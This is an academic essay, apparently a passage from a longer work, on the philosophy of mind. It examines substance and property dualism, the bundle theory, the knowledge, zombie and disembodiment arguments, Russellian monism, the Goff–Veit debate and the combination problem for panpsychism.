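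The objection from brain damage looks more serious. Paul Churchland argued that if reasoning, emotion and consciousness took place in a separate thing that used the brain only to receive sensations and send commands, drugs and injuries should leave them largely unaffected, but they alter all three. Lycan replies that soul theorists need not give the brain so small a role. A soul might need a brain to reason, just as most people need a calculator for complicated sums. This is a fair reply about reasoning, but it does not meet Hasker's point, because losing a calculator does not make a person unconscious. Soul theorists can account for anaesthesia by holding that consciousness itself depends on the brain, as Hasker does, but they then give up much of the independence that Descartes claimed for the soul.

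Lycan also raises two objections that apply only to property dualists. First, they say that a wholly physical object has a property that does not consist in any arrangement of its parts. Lycan considers this kind of emergence a serious liability, whereas there is nothing odd about an immaterial thing having immaterial properties. Second, they have to explain how a physical brain could become aware of its own non-physical properties. Lycan concludes that property dualism is "perhaps a little better off", but not enough for its defenders to boast about.

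Lycan's point about emergence seems weaker than he makes it. A soul theorist avoids the puzzle of how a physical thing could have a non-physical property, but has to explain where the soul came from. On Hasker's theory a brain produces it, and producing a new thing looks at least as remarkable as acquiring a new property. Lycan recognises the question and says only that it does not strike people as impossible in the same immediate way. His comparison also treats the two views as rival theories and assumes, for the sake of discussion, that no deductive argument for property dualism succeeds. Most property dualists hold their view because they think some such argument succeeds, so they will want to know whether that argument also leads to souls.

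According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Weir argues that dualists have to accept minds that could exist by themselves. Property dualists might be led to this conclusion by a common argument against physicalism. Many of them reject physicalism because they can conceive of an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience, and they infer that such a copy is possible. But a mind without a body seems about as easy to conceive, and a mind that could exist without a body, or anything else, is a substance in the sense of independence. Anyone who accepts the inference for the copy needs a reason to reject it for the bodiless mind. One possible reason is that a bodiless mind may not really be conceivable. For example, if a person remains the same person over time because of her relation to a particular body, there may be no coherent story about her going on without it.

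Of two prominent property dualists, Jackson later gave up the view for physicalism, and Chalmers, according to the encyclopedia, expressed a preference for substance dualism in 2016. Chalmers has explained that he meant "property dualism" to be neutral about whether there are non-physical things. Consistent with this, he defines dualism in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism* as the thesis that truths about consciousness are not all grounded in the truths of a completed physics, and he does not mention substances. In the same paper he counts himself a dualist only "in some moods", so his 2016 preference was for one form of a view he had been undecided about.

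### A soul or a bundle?

Even if Weir is right, a stream of experiences that can exist without a body might contain no single thing that lasts from one experience to the next. By accepting that independence, property dualists would then have got only as far as the Abhidharma philosophers, who denied that souls exist. To establish persistence too, soul theorists have to refute the bundle theory, on which a mind is nothing more than experiences related in the right way.

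Hume defended the theory by looking into his own mind, where he always found some particular perception, such as heat, love or pain, and never a self that had it. John Foster, a twentieth-century British dualist, replied that Hume was wrong to look for the self as one more item alongside his pains, because people are aware of a pain as something they have. Hume's followers deny that this awareness reveals any further thing, and more introspection seems unlikely to settle the matter.

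Lowe has an argument that does not depend on introspection. Suppose that two people have exactly similar toothaches at the same time. Neither the quality nor the timing makes these two pains rather than one, so Lowe says that there are two because two people have them. If we have to mention people to say which pain is which, we cannot define a person as a collection of pains and other experiences. Christopher Peacocke has suggested that the pains' causes and effects distinguish them. Lowe answers that the causes include somebody's being awake and paying attention, so this account still mentions a person. But a physicalist bundle theorist could say that the thing that is awake is a body.

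A better reply is that an experience may depend on the bundle it belongs to. Players in two separate chess games might make the same pawn move at the same moment. These are two moves because they belong to two games, yet few people would conclude that a game is a further thing that has the moves. This also helps with an older objection, which David Armstrong pressed. Bricks can exist apart from the house they make up, so if experiences make up a mind, a pain could apparently exist alone and belong to nobody. Hume accepted this, but most philosophers find it absurd. If experiences are more like chess moves than bricks, a bundle theorist does not have to accept that such a pain is possible.

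Hume himself became dissatisfied with his theory, partly because he thought that the mind never perceives any real connection between distinct things. Derek Parfit and Barry Dainton, his best-known modern successors, drop that assumption. They hold that experiences form one mind when they are co-conscious, meaning that someone has them together, as the woman with the burnt hand feels the throbbing while she hears the radio, and that people are directly aware of this relation. Because that description mentions "someone", bundle theorists have to treat the relation as basic to avoid assuming the subject they set out to replace. A pain or a patch of colour can easily seem like an item in a collection, but deciding and paying attention are harder to fit into a bundle because they seem more like things that somebody does.

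Spackman thinks that soul theorists have not yet met this challenge. He observes that even if nobody can think of a pain without thinking of someone in pain, this may be a fact about how people think. Soul theorists also have to explain what a soul is and why having one unifies a mind. If a soul is immaterial stuff with its own structure, it is no clearer why that stuff should support a single consciousness than why a brain should. Foster answered that nothing more can be said. He thought that each of us knows what it is to be a subject by being one, and that the demand for a further account came from treating the soul like a physical object. He therefore took the subject as basic, whereas Parfit and Dainton take co-consciousness as basic.

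## Does the hard problem favour panpsychism, souls or neither?

Most panpsychists and soul theorists agree that no description of a nervous system, however complete, would explain why a burn hurts. Philosophers have tried to prove from this that physicalism is false. The knowledge argument and the zombie argument are about experiences and leave open what has them. Descartes went further in his much older disembodiment argument, concluding that a mind could exist without a body.

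### What a deaf scientist learns

Frank Jackson made the knowledge argument famous in 1982 with the story of Mary, who learns everything about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version in which Harpo, who is deaf from birth, learns everything about hearing that physical and behavioural scientists could discover. Then surgeons give him his hearing, and he listens to a clarinet.

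1. Before the operation, Harpo knew every physical fact about hearing.
2. After the operation, he learns a fact about hearing that he did not know, namely what it is like.
3. So at least one fact about hearing is not a physical fact.

If this argument is sound, experiences have non-physical properties. But Harpo need not have a soul, because his brain could have those properties. The argument may not even establish property dualism. Harpo studied the kind of fact that physicists and physiologists discover. Russellian monists think such facts leave out what matter is in itself, so they can say that this was what he was missing. Alter and Nagasawa argue in *What is Russellian Monism?* that the knowledge argument is consistent with Russellian monism, and they think the zombie argument is too.

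Physicalists usually deny that Harpo learns a new fact. Those who give the ability reply hold that he gains only know-how, like someone who has read all about balance and then rides a bicycle for the first time. He can now recognise, remember and imagine the sound of a clarinet. But imagining that sound involves calling up something very like the experience of hearing it, so these physicalists still have to explain what he calls up. It also seems possible to have the knowledge without the skill. A listener can know exactly how an unfamiliar chord sounds while it lasts, yet be unable to recall or recognise it a minute later.

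Other physicalists accept that Harpo gains factual knowledge, but hold that he has only found a new way of thinking about a fact he already knew. This is the phenomenal concept strategy, named after the concepts people use to pick out experiences by how they feel. Its defenders compare these concepts with words like "here" and "now". A walker with a perfect map may not know which point on it is "here", and the map needs no additions when she finds out. Similarly, Harpo could have known all about a brain state without knowing that it was *this* one, the state he is in when the clarinet plays.

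The comparison with "here" is imperfect, because that word picks out a place without describing it, whereas Harpo seems to learn what the sound is like, not only that it is "this". Physicalists who use the strategy therefore have to explain how someone could grasp a quality so vividly through a concept without learning that the quality is a brain state. Their opponents have not shown that this is impossible to explain.

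### Zombies, water and pain

Many property dualists find it conceivable that an exact physical copy of a person could lack experience. Philosophers call such a copy a "zombie". The zombie twin of the woman at the stove would snatch her hand away, swear and rate her pain at 60, but would feel no pain. Chalmers is the best-known defender of the argument based on zombies.

1. Zombies are conceivable.
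2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical.

"Conceivable" means that careful reasoning finds no contradiction in the idea and that people can imagine the situation in enough detail to see that it makes sense. The final step depends on grounding. The party at Bill's house consists in the revelry there, so nobody could duplicate all the revelry and leave out the party. If someone could duplicate everything physical about the woman and leave out her pain, her pain doesn't consist in anything physical. As with Harpo, the most that follows is that experiences are non-physical. The argument is about bodies without minds, and it gives no reason to think that a mind could exist without a body.

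Some physicalists reject the first premise. An analytical behaviourist, for example, thinks that being in pain just is being disposed to behave in certain ways, so a creature that behaved exactly like the woman but felt nothing would be a contradiction in terms. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most professional philosophers accept that zombies are conceivable. The dispute is mainly about whether it follows that they are possible.

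Our ability to conceive of zombies may not show that they are possible. People can apparently conceive of water that is not H2O, yet Saul Kripke persuaded most philosophers that water could not have been anything else. If water is H2O, then a different liquid on another planet would not be water, however much it looked and tasted like it. A physicalist can likewise say that we can conceive of a zombie, which has the brain activity but not the pain, only because we don't see that the pain is the brain activity.

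Chalmers replies that "water" and "pain" work differently. He distinguishes two ways of applying a word to an imagined situation. The word's primary intension is what it picks out when we suppose that the situation is how things actually are. If chemists announced tomorrow that the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers had always been some other compound, XYZ, we would say that water is XYZ. The word's secondary intension is what it picks out when we keep fixed what the stuff actually is and ask what would count as that stuff if things had been different. Since water is in fact H2O, only H2O would count.

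Someone who claims to conceive of water that is not H2O is therefore imagining something possible, a world with XYZ in its lakes. Their mistake is to call the XYZ water. Chalmers thinks that nobody could make a similar mistake about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can look like water without being water. The two intensions of "pain" coincide, so when we conceive of a duplicate that feels no pain, we cannot have accidentally included some hidden essence of pain.

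This reply works well against the comparison with water, but Chalmers acknowledges a gap in it. Even if "pain" does not work like "water", the terms of physics might. "Mass" could refer to whatever intrinsic property underlies bodies' resistance to acceleration. In that case, people who imagine a zombie may be imagining something with the same structure and behaviour as a human but a different intrinsic nature, which would not be a full duplicate. Chalmers therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

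Physicalists can also say that brain states necessitate pains even though no amount of reasoning would reveal this, and that no confusion over words explains why it seems otherwise. Chalmers calls this a "strong necessity" and objects that there seem to be no other examples. A physicalist who thinks that pain is identical with a brain state will not be troubled by this, because a thing needs no further law or reason to be itself. However, this reply presupposes the identity, and the argument arose from doubts about that identity.

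Brian Cutter's *The Inconceivability Argument* (2023) starts from our inability to conceive of physical truths grounding truths about experience, and treats inconceivability as a guide to falsity. It does not infer what is possible from what is conceivable, so it is more modest about what the imagination can establish. Cutter thinks people can reasonably accept this argument while rejecting the one about zombies, but not the reverse. However, an inability to conceive of something may only reflect ignorance, as it did for people who believed in a vital force.

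### A mind without a body

Descartes's argument has the same form as the argument about zombies, with the mind and the body exchanged.

1. I can conceive of my mind existing without my body.
2. If I can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. So my mind could exist without my body.
4. So my mind is a different thing from my body.

Descartes supported the first premise with his method of doubt. An elaborate delusion could have made him believe he had arms, legs and a beating heart, and he might not even have a brain, but he could not doubt that he was conscious. He supported the second with the principle that whatever he could clearly and distinctly conceive was possible. The conclusion follows because nothing can exist without itself.

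If the argument is sound, a mind is a separable thing, which is a stronger conclusion than Harpo or zombies could support. It still wouldn't follow that minds ever do exist without bodies, that they survive death, or that one subject lasts from each moment to the next. Kripke's related argument has a narrower conclusion. He finds it conceivable that a particular pain could occur without the particular brain state that physicalists identify it with. If he is right, the pain is not that brain state, but nothing follows about whether a person could exist without a brain.

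In 1641 the French theologian Antoine Arnauld raised an objection to Descartes that still has force. Someone could be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt that the square on its longest side equals the sum of the squares on the other two. They would be wrong to conclude that a right-angled triangle could lack that property. Similarly, Descartes could be certain that he was thinking and doubt that he had a body, even if having a body was part of his nature.

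Modern critics focus on the word "I". A man who has lost his memory might read a biography of himself and find it conceivable that he is not the person described. This is impossible, since he is that person. He can conceive of it only because he can use "I" to refer to himself without knowing who or what he is. In the same way, the thing Descartes called "I" could have been a living body, even if he could conceive of himself without one.

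Chalmers's distinction makes this weakness easier to see. He could argue that "pain" has no hidden essence because how a pain feels is all there is to being a pain. But "I" looks much more like "water", since it picks out whoever is thinking, and we may have to investigate to find out what that thinker is. A person can therefore accept that zombies are possible and still reasonably reject Descartes's argument. Ralph Weir's disembodiment argument avoids "I" and similar words, but soul theorists who use it need another way to show that the mind in question is a person and not just some experiences that could occur alone.

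### Denying that anything is left over

All these arguments assume that people know what experience is by having it. Illusionists reject this. They hold that experience as philosophers usually describe it does not exist, so Harpo has nothing to discover and a zombie would lack nothing that we have. A zombie would insist that it was conscious as sincerely as anyone else, and illusionists point out that the same brain processes would explain its claim and ours.

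Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, gives a critic's account of the best-known version, Dennett's. Dennett denied that any qualities are private, ineffable, intrinsic and directly known. He accepted that people have experiences, but thought their intuitions misled them about what experiences are. Almost everyone responds that seeing red includes the redness itself, not just the states that lead people to report it. Dennett answered that this response is not evidence. Love asks what first-person reports are then evidence of, and finds it strange that anyone should lose their own sense of being present to an argument.

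One answer to Love's question is that reports could be evidence of how the brain represents its own states. Whether that answer is enough depends partly on how well illusionists can explain why dualism seems so obvious to so many people. But their position is less extravagant than critics make it sound, because an illusionist can agree that burns hurt, that this matters, and that doctors should relieve it. Illusionists and their critics disagree about whether hurting involves a quality that a complete account of what it does would leave out.

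### From "not physical" to "everywhere"

Even if physicalism is false, it takes much more argument to show that electrons are conscious. In his 1979 chapter *Panpsychism*, Nagel tried to supply that argument with four premises, each of which he thought more plausible than its denial.

1. Material composition: a living organism is a complex material system, with no ingredients besides matter.
2. Nonreductionism: mental states are not physical properties of the organism, and its physical properties do not imply them.
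3. Realism: mental states are nevertheless properties of the organism, since there is no soul to have them.
4. Nonemergence: apart from its relations to other things, all the properties of a complex system derive from the properties of its parts and the way the parts affect one another when combined.

If mental states derive from the parts of an organism, but not from the physical properties of those parts, then the parts must have non-physical properties. All matter must have these properties, because any matter could end up in an organism. Nagel imagines somebody bringing matter from another galaxy to Earth and growing grass in it. A cow eats the grass, a pregnant woman drinks the cow's milk, and some of the matter becomes part of her child's brain.

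Nagel called a property "physical" if scientists could arrive at it by explaining familiar physical things, as they did with electric charge. He thought nobody could arrive at consciousness this way. For example, someone who infers from a drought that the rain god is angry relies on what they know of human anger as well as on the weather. Nagel also allowed that the basic properties might be neither mental nor physical but give rise to both kinds of phenomena. He was willing to call this panpsychism too, although it is closer to what is now called panprotopsychism.

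Nonemergence depends on a demanding view of causes. Nagel believed that a true cause makes its effect happen, and that regular correlation is at best a sign of one. Given what heat and water are, water heated far enough at normal pressure has to boil. The hardness of a diamond follows from what its atoms are and how they affect other things. No one can see why a brain process has to produce pain, so Nagel concluded that brains have ingredients with properties we don't know about.

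Galen Strawson argued for a similar conclusion in 2006. He agreed that new properties can emerge when things combine. No single molecule of H2O is liquid, but it is easy to understand how molecules that slide past one another make up a liquid. Strawson objected to brute emergence, in which something wholly non-experiential gives rise to experience and nothing about that thing would make this intelligible, even in principle. He thought that such emergence would be a miracle every time it occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Buddhist monk Guifeng Zongmi made a similar point in Tang dynasty China when he asked how awareness could suddenly arise in humans if the qi, or vital stuff, that they are made of has none.

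Property dualists can hold that the laws connecting brain states with experiences need no further explanation, a view Nagel and Strawson call unacceptable. Every science ends in some laws that nobody can explain, so adding a few more is not obviously irrational. But the familiar basic laws concern simple things, whereas these would apply only to matter in very complicated arrangements. Herbert Feigl called such laws "nomological danglers" because they hang loose from the rest of physical law.

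A different reply counts more against panpsychism in particular. If brains need special ingredients, unknown properties that are not conscious might work as well as conscious ones. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, point out that Russellian monism has a physicalist version. Strawson would answer that experience can't intelligibly come from anything non-experiential, whatever its other properties. But the usual reason for believing this is that structure and behaviour only yield more structure and behaviour. That is a reason to look for properties beyond structure, but it leaves open whether those properties are conscious.

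Goff has conceded much of this. In a post for Oxford University Press (2017), he wrote that until someone explains how tiny minds combine into a big one, panpsychists have no obvious advantage over other Russellian monists in explaining human and animal consciousness. He prefers to rest his case on simplicity. This makes Strawson's argument look less important than its reputation suggests. It challenges the view that experience just appears at some level of complexity, but it does not show that experience exists at the most basic level of reality.

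A soul theorist need not dispute this reasoning about ingredients, because she rejects material composition. She thinks a person is or has something immaterial, so human experience does not have to derive from properties of matter. She will also reject the part of Nagel's realism that excludes souls. Hasker, who thinks the soul emerges from the brain, must reject nonemergence too. He departs from it further than property dualists do, because he thinks a new individual emerges.

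Nagel accepted that denying material composition leads to dualism, but he thought dualists would still face the puzzle about causes. If body and soul are merely correlated, nothing makes the soul feel pain when the hand burns. If the burn necessitates the pain, either the body has properties that let it affect a soul, or the soul has properties that let bodies affect it. Nagel took the first kind of property to be mental, or at least non-physical, and the second to be physical. A soul theorist who shares his view of causes may therefore end up attributing non-physical properties to the body, which souls were supposed to make unnecessary. She can avoid this by accepting laws that have no deeper explanation, but then she can't object when a property dualist accepts such laws without positing a soul.

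Nagel had little enthusiasm for panpsychism. He added it to a list of "mutually incompatible and hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem, and he warned that arguing by elimination is dangerous because nobody has thought of every possibility.

### Is Russellian monism a stable position?

Russellian monism appeals to people who want a middle way between physicalism and dualism. In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter argues that people who reject physicalism because of the usual arguments, such as the zombie argument, have similar grounds for rejecting Russellian monism and should become dualists.

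The problem is a general form of the one Chalmers raised for Coleman with awareness zombies. Whatever hidden properties a Russellian monist attributes to the woman's brain, it seems conceivable that another brain could have them all, in the same arrangement, without any pain. If whatever is conceivable is possible, her pain doesn't consist in the hidden properties either. A panpsychist may say that the hidden properties are themselves experiences, but it seems no harder to conceive of many tiny experiences without her pain than of neurons without it.

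Panprotopsychists can answer that they don't know what the hidden properties are, and that nobody can properly conceive of a thing being present or absent without knowing what it is. This defence is reasonable, but physicalists may want to use it too, by saying that zombies seem conceivable only because neuroscience is so incomplete. Panprotopsychists will object that more neuroscience would only reveal more structure. That difference keeps their position from collapsing immediately, but it makes their case depend on properties they can't describe. Panpsychists can less easily plead ignorance, because they say that the basic properties are experiential and usually think that people know what experience is.

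Cutter's argument can also lead away from dualism. If the same kind of reasoning counts against every view on which human experience consists in something simpler, the reasoning itself may be flawed. *Rethinking the Motivation for Russellian Panpsychism* accepts that Russellian panpsychism faces its own conceivability argument, but holds that all such arguments are flawed and that panpsychism may still be the best available solution on other grounds. Anyone who agrees gives up one of the main reasons for rejecting physicalism.

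### Walter Veit and Philip Goff

A public dispute in 2026 between Goff and Walter Veit, a philosopher at the University of Reading, centred on much the same disagreement as the one about Harpo. Veit has argued that consciousness evolved to help animals handle difficult trade-offs. In January, he compared panpsychism with creationism in *Is consciousness everywhere?* (Veit, 2026). He thinks panpsychists infer from an unfinished science of consciousness that science must fail, just as creationists treated gaps in the record of evolution as a reason to reject the whole theory. He writes that the science of consciousness is only about 50 years old and that biologists don't yet fully understand a single neuron.

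Goff and Veit both appeal to Darwin. Goff wrote in *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism* (2018) that Russell and Eddington had done for consciousness what Darwin did for life. Veit's comparison with creationism is a fair warning against arguing from slow progress alone. But Goff argues that quantitative descriptions could never capture the qualities of experience, so more of the same kind of progress would not help. If he is wrong, it is because his claim about quantitative descriptions is false, and the youth of neuroscience does not show that it is.

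In February Veit published another criticism, Goff replied in the comments, and the two argued for five days. Veit (2026) published the exchange in *My Debate With Philip Goff* on 2 December and wrote that no real winner had emerged. Goff began by conceding that people can be wrong about their own consciousness and do not know what consciousness is like in every creature. But he asked whether a neuroscientist blind from birth could ever know what it is like to see red.

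Veit answered that the blind neuroscientist could learn something about colour experience. He thinks that Donald Griffin and others who studied bats understand what it is like to be a bat much better than most people do. Goff agreed that she could learn a great deal about the structure of colour experience, but asked whether she would know its qualitative character. They agree that science can reveal something about experience from the outside, but disagree about whether it leaves out some quality.

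Veit also put a dilemma to Goff. If science never reveals the intrinsic nature of anything, it fails to explain non-conscious things too, and consciousness is not a special case. If science sometimes reveals what things fundamentally are, there is no reason to rule this out for consciousness. A Russellian monist can accept the first alternative and say that in most cases people only want to know what a thing does. With pain they also know how it feels, so they notice that the scientific account leaves something out. Illusionists and their opponents disagree about whether people really know how pain feels or only seem to.

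Veit also complains that panpsychism makes no difference to anyone's work. He repeats Keith Frankish's story about a meeting where Goff assured Dennett that he could keep all his explanations of the brain and simply add that brain processes have an intrinsic nature. Dennett asked whether there was any grant money for this and, when told there was quite a lot, said it sounded attractive, "because there's no work to do!" The physicist Sean Carroll argues more formally in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)* that panpsychists who leave the equations of physics unchanged must accept that zombies obeying those equations would write the same books about consciousness. He takes this as a reason to prefer physicalism.

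Defenders of Goff reply that Veit has a metaphysics of his own. footnotes2plato argues in *Heaven Save Us from Metaphysics in Denial* that scientists produce models that predict well, but inferring what exists from a successful model takes a philosophical argument. This is true, so Veit can't dismiss Goff's question merely because it is philosophical. But this point doesn't favour panpsychism over any other answer.

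Goff's thought experiment about a blind neuroscientist doesn't favour panpsychism over souls either. One reader in the discussion could not see how anyone disagreed with Goff about consciousness, but added, "I'm a dualist, not a panpsychist."

### What the hard problem leaves open

If physicalists are right about Harpo and the zombies, the hard problem supports neither panpsychism nor souls. Panpsychists could still argue that matter needs an intrinsic nature, and soul theorists could try to argue from the unity and identity of persons. If physicalists are wrong, panpsychists have less left to prove than soul theorists. They already have properties that physicists do not describe, and need a reason to think that these are experiential and belong to all matter. Soul theorists have to show that the thing that has the experiences is not the organism. Neither Harpo nor the zombies help to show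 that. Descartes's argument addresses it directly, but is weakest in its use of the word "I".

Panpsychists have no comparable advantage in explaining experience. Goff (2009) pointed out that the experience that needs explaining is the kind common sense attributes to organisms, such as the pain of a burn. Attributing experience to electrons does not explain this pain until someone shows how the electrons' experience leads to it. Love asks how anyone could state or test the laws that would connect physical states with experiences, and the same question arises for a soul theorist who says that a damaged hand causes pain in an immaterial subject. He thinks science is the wrong tool for the hard problem, as it would be for finding the meaning of life. He does not infer that experiences are non-physical, since a physical event might have a subjective description that no objective description could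 replace.

Nagel came closer than most panpsychists to seeing what attracts people to souls. He thought realism might be the weakest of his premises, because it did not seem to him that when a mouse is frightened, "a small material object is frightened". Fear needs someone to feel it, and he could not see how a material object could be that someone. He had the same difficulty with an immaterial object, so he did not think giving the mouse a soul would help.

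## Why is it hard to build one mind out of many?

Constitutive panpsychists hold that a person's experience is made up of the simpler experiences of smaller things, so they have to explain how separate experiences could combine into one. William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) contains the classic statement of the difficulty. James imagined a hundred feelings packed as closely together as possible. Each remains the feeling it always was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", with no access to the others. If a hundred-and-first feeling then appeared, belonging to the whole group, it would be something new. The hundred might cause it by some curious law, but nobody could deduce it from them. James also imagined twelve men, each given one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

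James saw the appeal of the theory he was attacking. Evolution, as he understood it, only rearranges atoms that existed from the start, and consciousness does not look like a rearrangement of atoms. He agreed that if evolution was to run smoothly, some form of consciousness must have existed from the beginning. He compared saying that the first consciousness was very faint to a girl in a novel excusing her illegitimate baby by saying that it is very small. Even a faint consciousness would be something new that rearranging atoms did not explain.

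James doubted that anything combines, not only minds. In his view, hydrogen and oxygen do not make a further thing called water. The old atoms have only taken up new positions, and the "new properties" are their joint effects on other things, such as our sense organs. Few philosophers would now go this far, and this argument counts no more against compound minds than against water. But James had another reason, which applies only to minds. A statue can be a mass of particles in itself and still appear to a spectator as a single thing, whereas there is no difference between how a feeling is and how it feels. James therefore asked in what sense one feeling could be a thousand others if it is unlike each of them.

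William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995. Chalmers (2016), in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides it into three problems, because every experience has a subject, certain qualities and a structure. Suppose a woman in a concert hall is looking at a red curtain while an oboist plays a note. Constitutive panpsychists who start from particles have to explain how the many tiny subjects in her brain make up one subject who sees the curtain and hears the note together. They also have to explain where the red and the sound of the oboe come from, since particles presumably experience neither, and why the curtain looks like a smooth expanse when nothing in her brain resembles one. Chalmers warns that separate solutions to these problems might be incompatible.

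### Points of view

Coleman (2014) argues in *The Real Combination Problem* that subjects cannot combine. He models combination on the water molecule, an example that James dismissed. The hydrogen and oxygen atoms are altered by sharing electrons, but all three survive and keep contributing to the molecule, which would not exist if any one of them were removed. Coleman thinks subjects would have to combine in the same way, because panpsychists posit basic consciousness to explain human consciousness, much as physicists use the charges of particles to explain the charges of larger things.

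To make the task as easy as possible, suppose that one particle in the woman's brain experiences only red and another only the note. (The original example uses red and blue.) Coleman's argument then runs as follows.

1. If the particles combine to form the woman's mind, their points of view survive as parts of hers.
2. What a point of view leaves out is as essential to it as what it includes.
3. So if the first particle's point of view were part of the woman's, she would experience red and nothing else.
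4. She experiences red together with the note.
5. So the particle's point of view is not part of hers, and the particles have not combined to form her mind.

Coleman allows that the red and the sound might both become part of her experience, as patches of paint become part of a picture, but he denies that either particle's perspective could. If the first particle stopped being a subject but the redness stayed in the woman's experience, nothing would change for her, so the particle's perspective contributes nothing to her experience. Panpsychists could say instead that the particles' minds vanish when hers appears. Coleman replies that those minds would then be causes of hers rather than parts of it, which is the emergentism that constitutive panpsychists wanted to avoid.

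The third step is open to question, because wholes don't usually share the limits of their parts. A brick that weighs only two kilograms can belong to a wall that weighs a tonne. Panpsychists can likewise say that the particle experiences only red, while the woman it belongs to experiences more. Coleman could answer, as James did, that there is nothing to an experience beyond how it is for someone, so a perspective not apparent to the woman cannot be part of hers. This claim about experience is plausible but not obviously true, though panpsychists who deny it must accept that a mind can have parts its owner never notices.

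### Zombies with conscious particles

Goff (2009), in *Why Panpsychism doesn't Help Us Explain Consciousness*, makes a weaker claim that is harder to reject. He argues that nobody could deduce a human mind from facts about smaller minds, but leaves open whether smaller minds might still compose one. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find in the literature both the claim that small-scale experience doesn't guarantee human experience and the claim that the notion of combining subjects is incoherent.

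Goff imagines a "microexperiential zombie", a physical copy of a person in which the particles are conscious but the whole is not. One example is his "itchy twin", in which every particle feels itchy. If someone stuck a knife in this twin, it would scream and run away but feel no pain. Itchiness may be a poor ingredient for a human mind, so Goff also imagines a "fragmented twin" made from the best ingredients he can think of. One particle feels cold, another feels tired, another smells roast beef, and so on, until each aspect of Goff's own experience belongs to some particle. The concert-goer's fragmented twin would have one particle that sees the red of the curtain and another that hears the oboe's note, but it still seems conceivable that nobody there experiences both.

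1. Whatever experiences the particles have, it is conceivable that they have them, in a body physically just like the woman's, without her experience occurring.
2. If this is conceivable, nobody could deduce her experience from the physical facts and the experiences of the particles.
3. Panpsychists solve the hard problem only if such a deduction is possible in principle.
4. So adding experiences to particles does not solve the hard problem.

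Goff supports the first premise with a principle he calls No Summing of Subjects, on which the existence of some subjects never entails the existence of another. By contrast, if three parts of a table are in certain places, it follows that something occupies all three places together. Goff allows one exception to the premise, a particle that has the woman's whole experience by itself. But that particle's experience would have to change with what her entire body was doing. He compares this to supposing that a particle in a dog's bladder is affected by belonging to a dog rather than a cat.

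Many physicalists can dismiss these creatures as they dismiss ordinary zombies, by denying either that they are conceivable or that being conceivable shows they are possible. Panpsychists who use the zombie argument against physicalism can't give either reply, because their own argument moves from what is conceivable to what is possible. Chalmers shows how the same step strengthens Goff's conclusion. If the particles could have all their experiences without the woman having hers, then her experience does not consist in theirs, and constitutive panpsychism is false. Goff points out that both arguments use the same kinds of concept, physical concepts and concepts of experience, so it is hard to see how the step could be legitimate in only one of them.

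Panpsychists can defend their view by appealing to our ignorance, as panprotopsychists do. The objection that structure yields only more structure does not apply to the experiences of particles, and nobody knows what those experiences are like. Chalmers has some sympathy with this defense. He imagines a scientist who has never seen red but knows what it is like to be a quark, a photon and every other fundamental entity. She might still be unable to work out what it is like to see red, but he thinks we know too little about such experiences to be confident of that.

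Goff answers that his argument works whatever the particles' experiences are like, because the particles having them are still subjects, and subjects do not sum. If panpsychists add that a particle's experience has some hidden aspect besides how it feels, Goff asks why that aspect could not explain our consciousness by itself, in which case they might as well become panprotopsychists.

This answer is only as strong as the principle of No Summing of Subjects. Goff says that the principle is plausible on reflection and that it explains why his twins seem conceivable. Anyone who doubts that we can properly conceive of a particle's experience will doubt both reasons for accepting it. So the two cases differ, and panpsychists can reject Goff's argument without giving up the one about ordinary zombies. But at best they have shown that the deduction might be possible, without giving the deduction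 itself.

### Too few qualities

Even if particles could combine into one subject, panpsychists would still have to explain its experiences of red and of the sound of the oboe. Russellian panpsychists think that basic experiences underlie the handful of basic physical properties, such as mass and charge. Those few kinds of experience have to produce every colour, smell, taste, sound and pain. Chalmers calls this the palette problem.

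Coleman sees no serious difficulty in combining qualities. Red and blue paint make purple, and the flavours of a meal blend into one overall taste. James had already questioned such examples. He observed that people can mix coloured things and get a new feeling from the mixture, but nobody can combine a feeling of red and a feeling of green to make a feeling of yellow. If anyone could, two minutes of introspection would have settled centuries of argument about colour. Paint is poor evidence that experiences blend, because it mixes in the pot before anyone looks at it.

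The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had a better example, based on musical notes. People hear taps as separate at up to about sixteen a second. Above that rate, the taps merge into a note, which rises in pitch as they speed up. Spencer inferred that the experience of a note consists of many tiny experiences, and he suspected that every sensation was made up of one basic unit, similar to a faint shock. James replied that the example was also consistent with the taps merging in the nerves before anyone feels anything. In the same way, rapid electric shocks to a frog's muscle produce one steady contraction instead of a series of twitches. If James was right, the woman's experience of the oboe goes with a single brain process and contains no smaller experiences.

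Blending also tends to produce more of the same kind of thing, as mixed colours are still colours. Ingredients that could produce both an experience of red and an experience of a musical note would have to be more basic than colour or sound, and nobody can say what they would be like. Mendelovici (2019), in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, adds that some qualities seem to have no parts. The experience of a red square may have redness and squareness as parts, but redness itself has no apparent parts that could combine to form it.

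Chalmers considers the palette argument inconclusive, because a few physical properties turned out to account for the whole variety of physical things, and a few basic qualities might likewise account for the variety of experience. The palette problem therefore mainly shows that panpsychists need a theory of how a few qualities could produce so many experiences, and gives less reason to think that no such theory could succeed.

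### Smooth experience and a granular brain

The red curtain fills part of the woman's view without a gap, while the brain activity that goes with it takes place in a great many separate cells. Chalmers turns this mismatch into an argument, which in simplified form is:

1. If Russellian panpsychism is true, basic experiences have the same structure as basic physical properties. If mass varies along a single scale, for example, so does the experience that underlies it.
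2. If constitutive panpsychism is true, the structure of basic experiences makes up the structure of the woman's experience.
3. Basic physical structure makes up only larger physical structures, such as that of her brain.
4. So her experience should have the structure of something physical, presumably her brain.
5. It does not.

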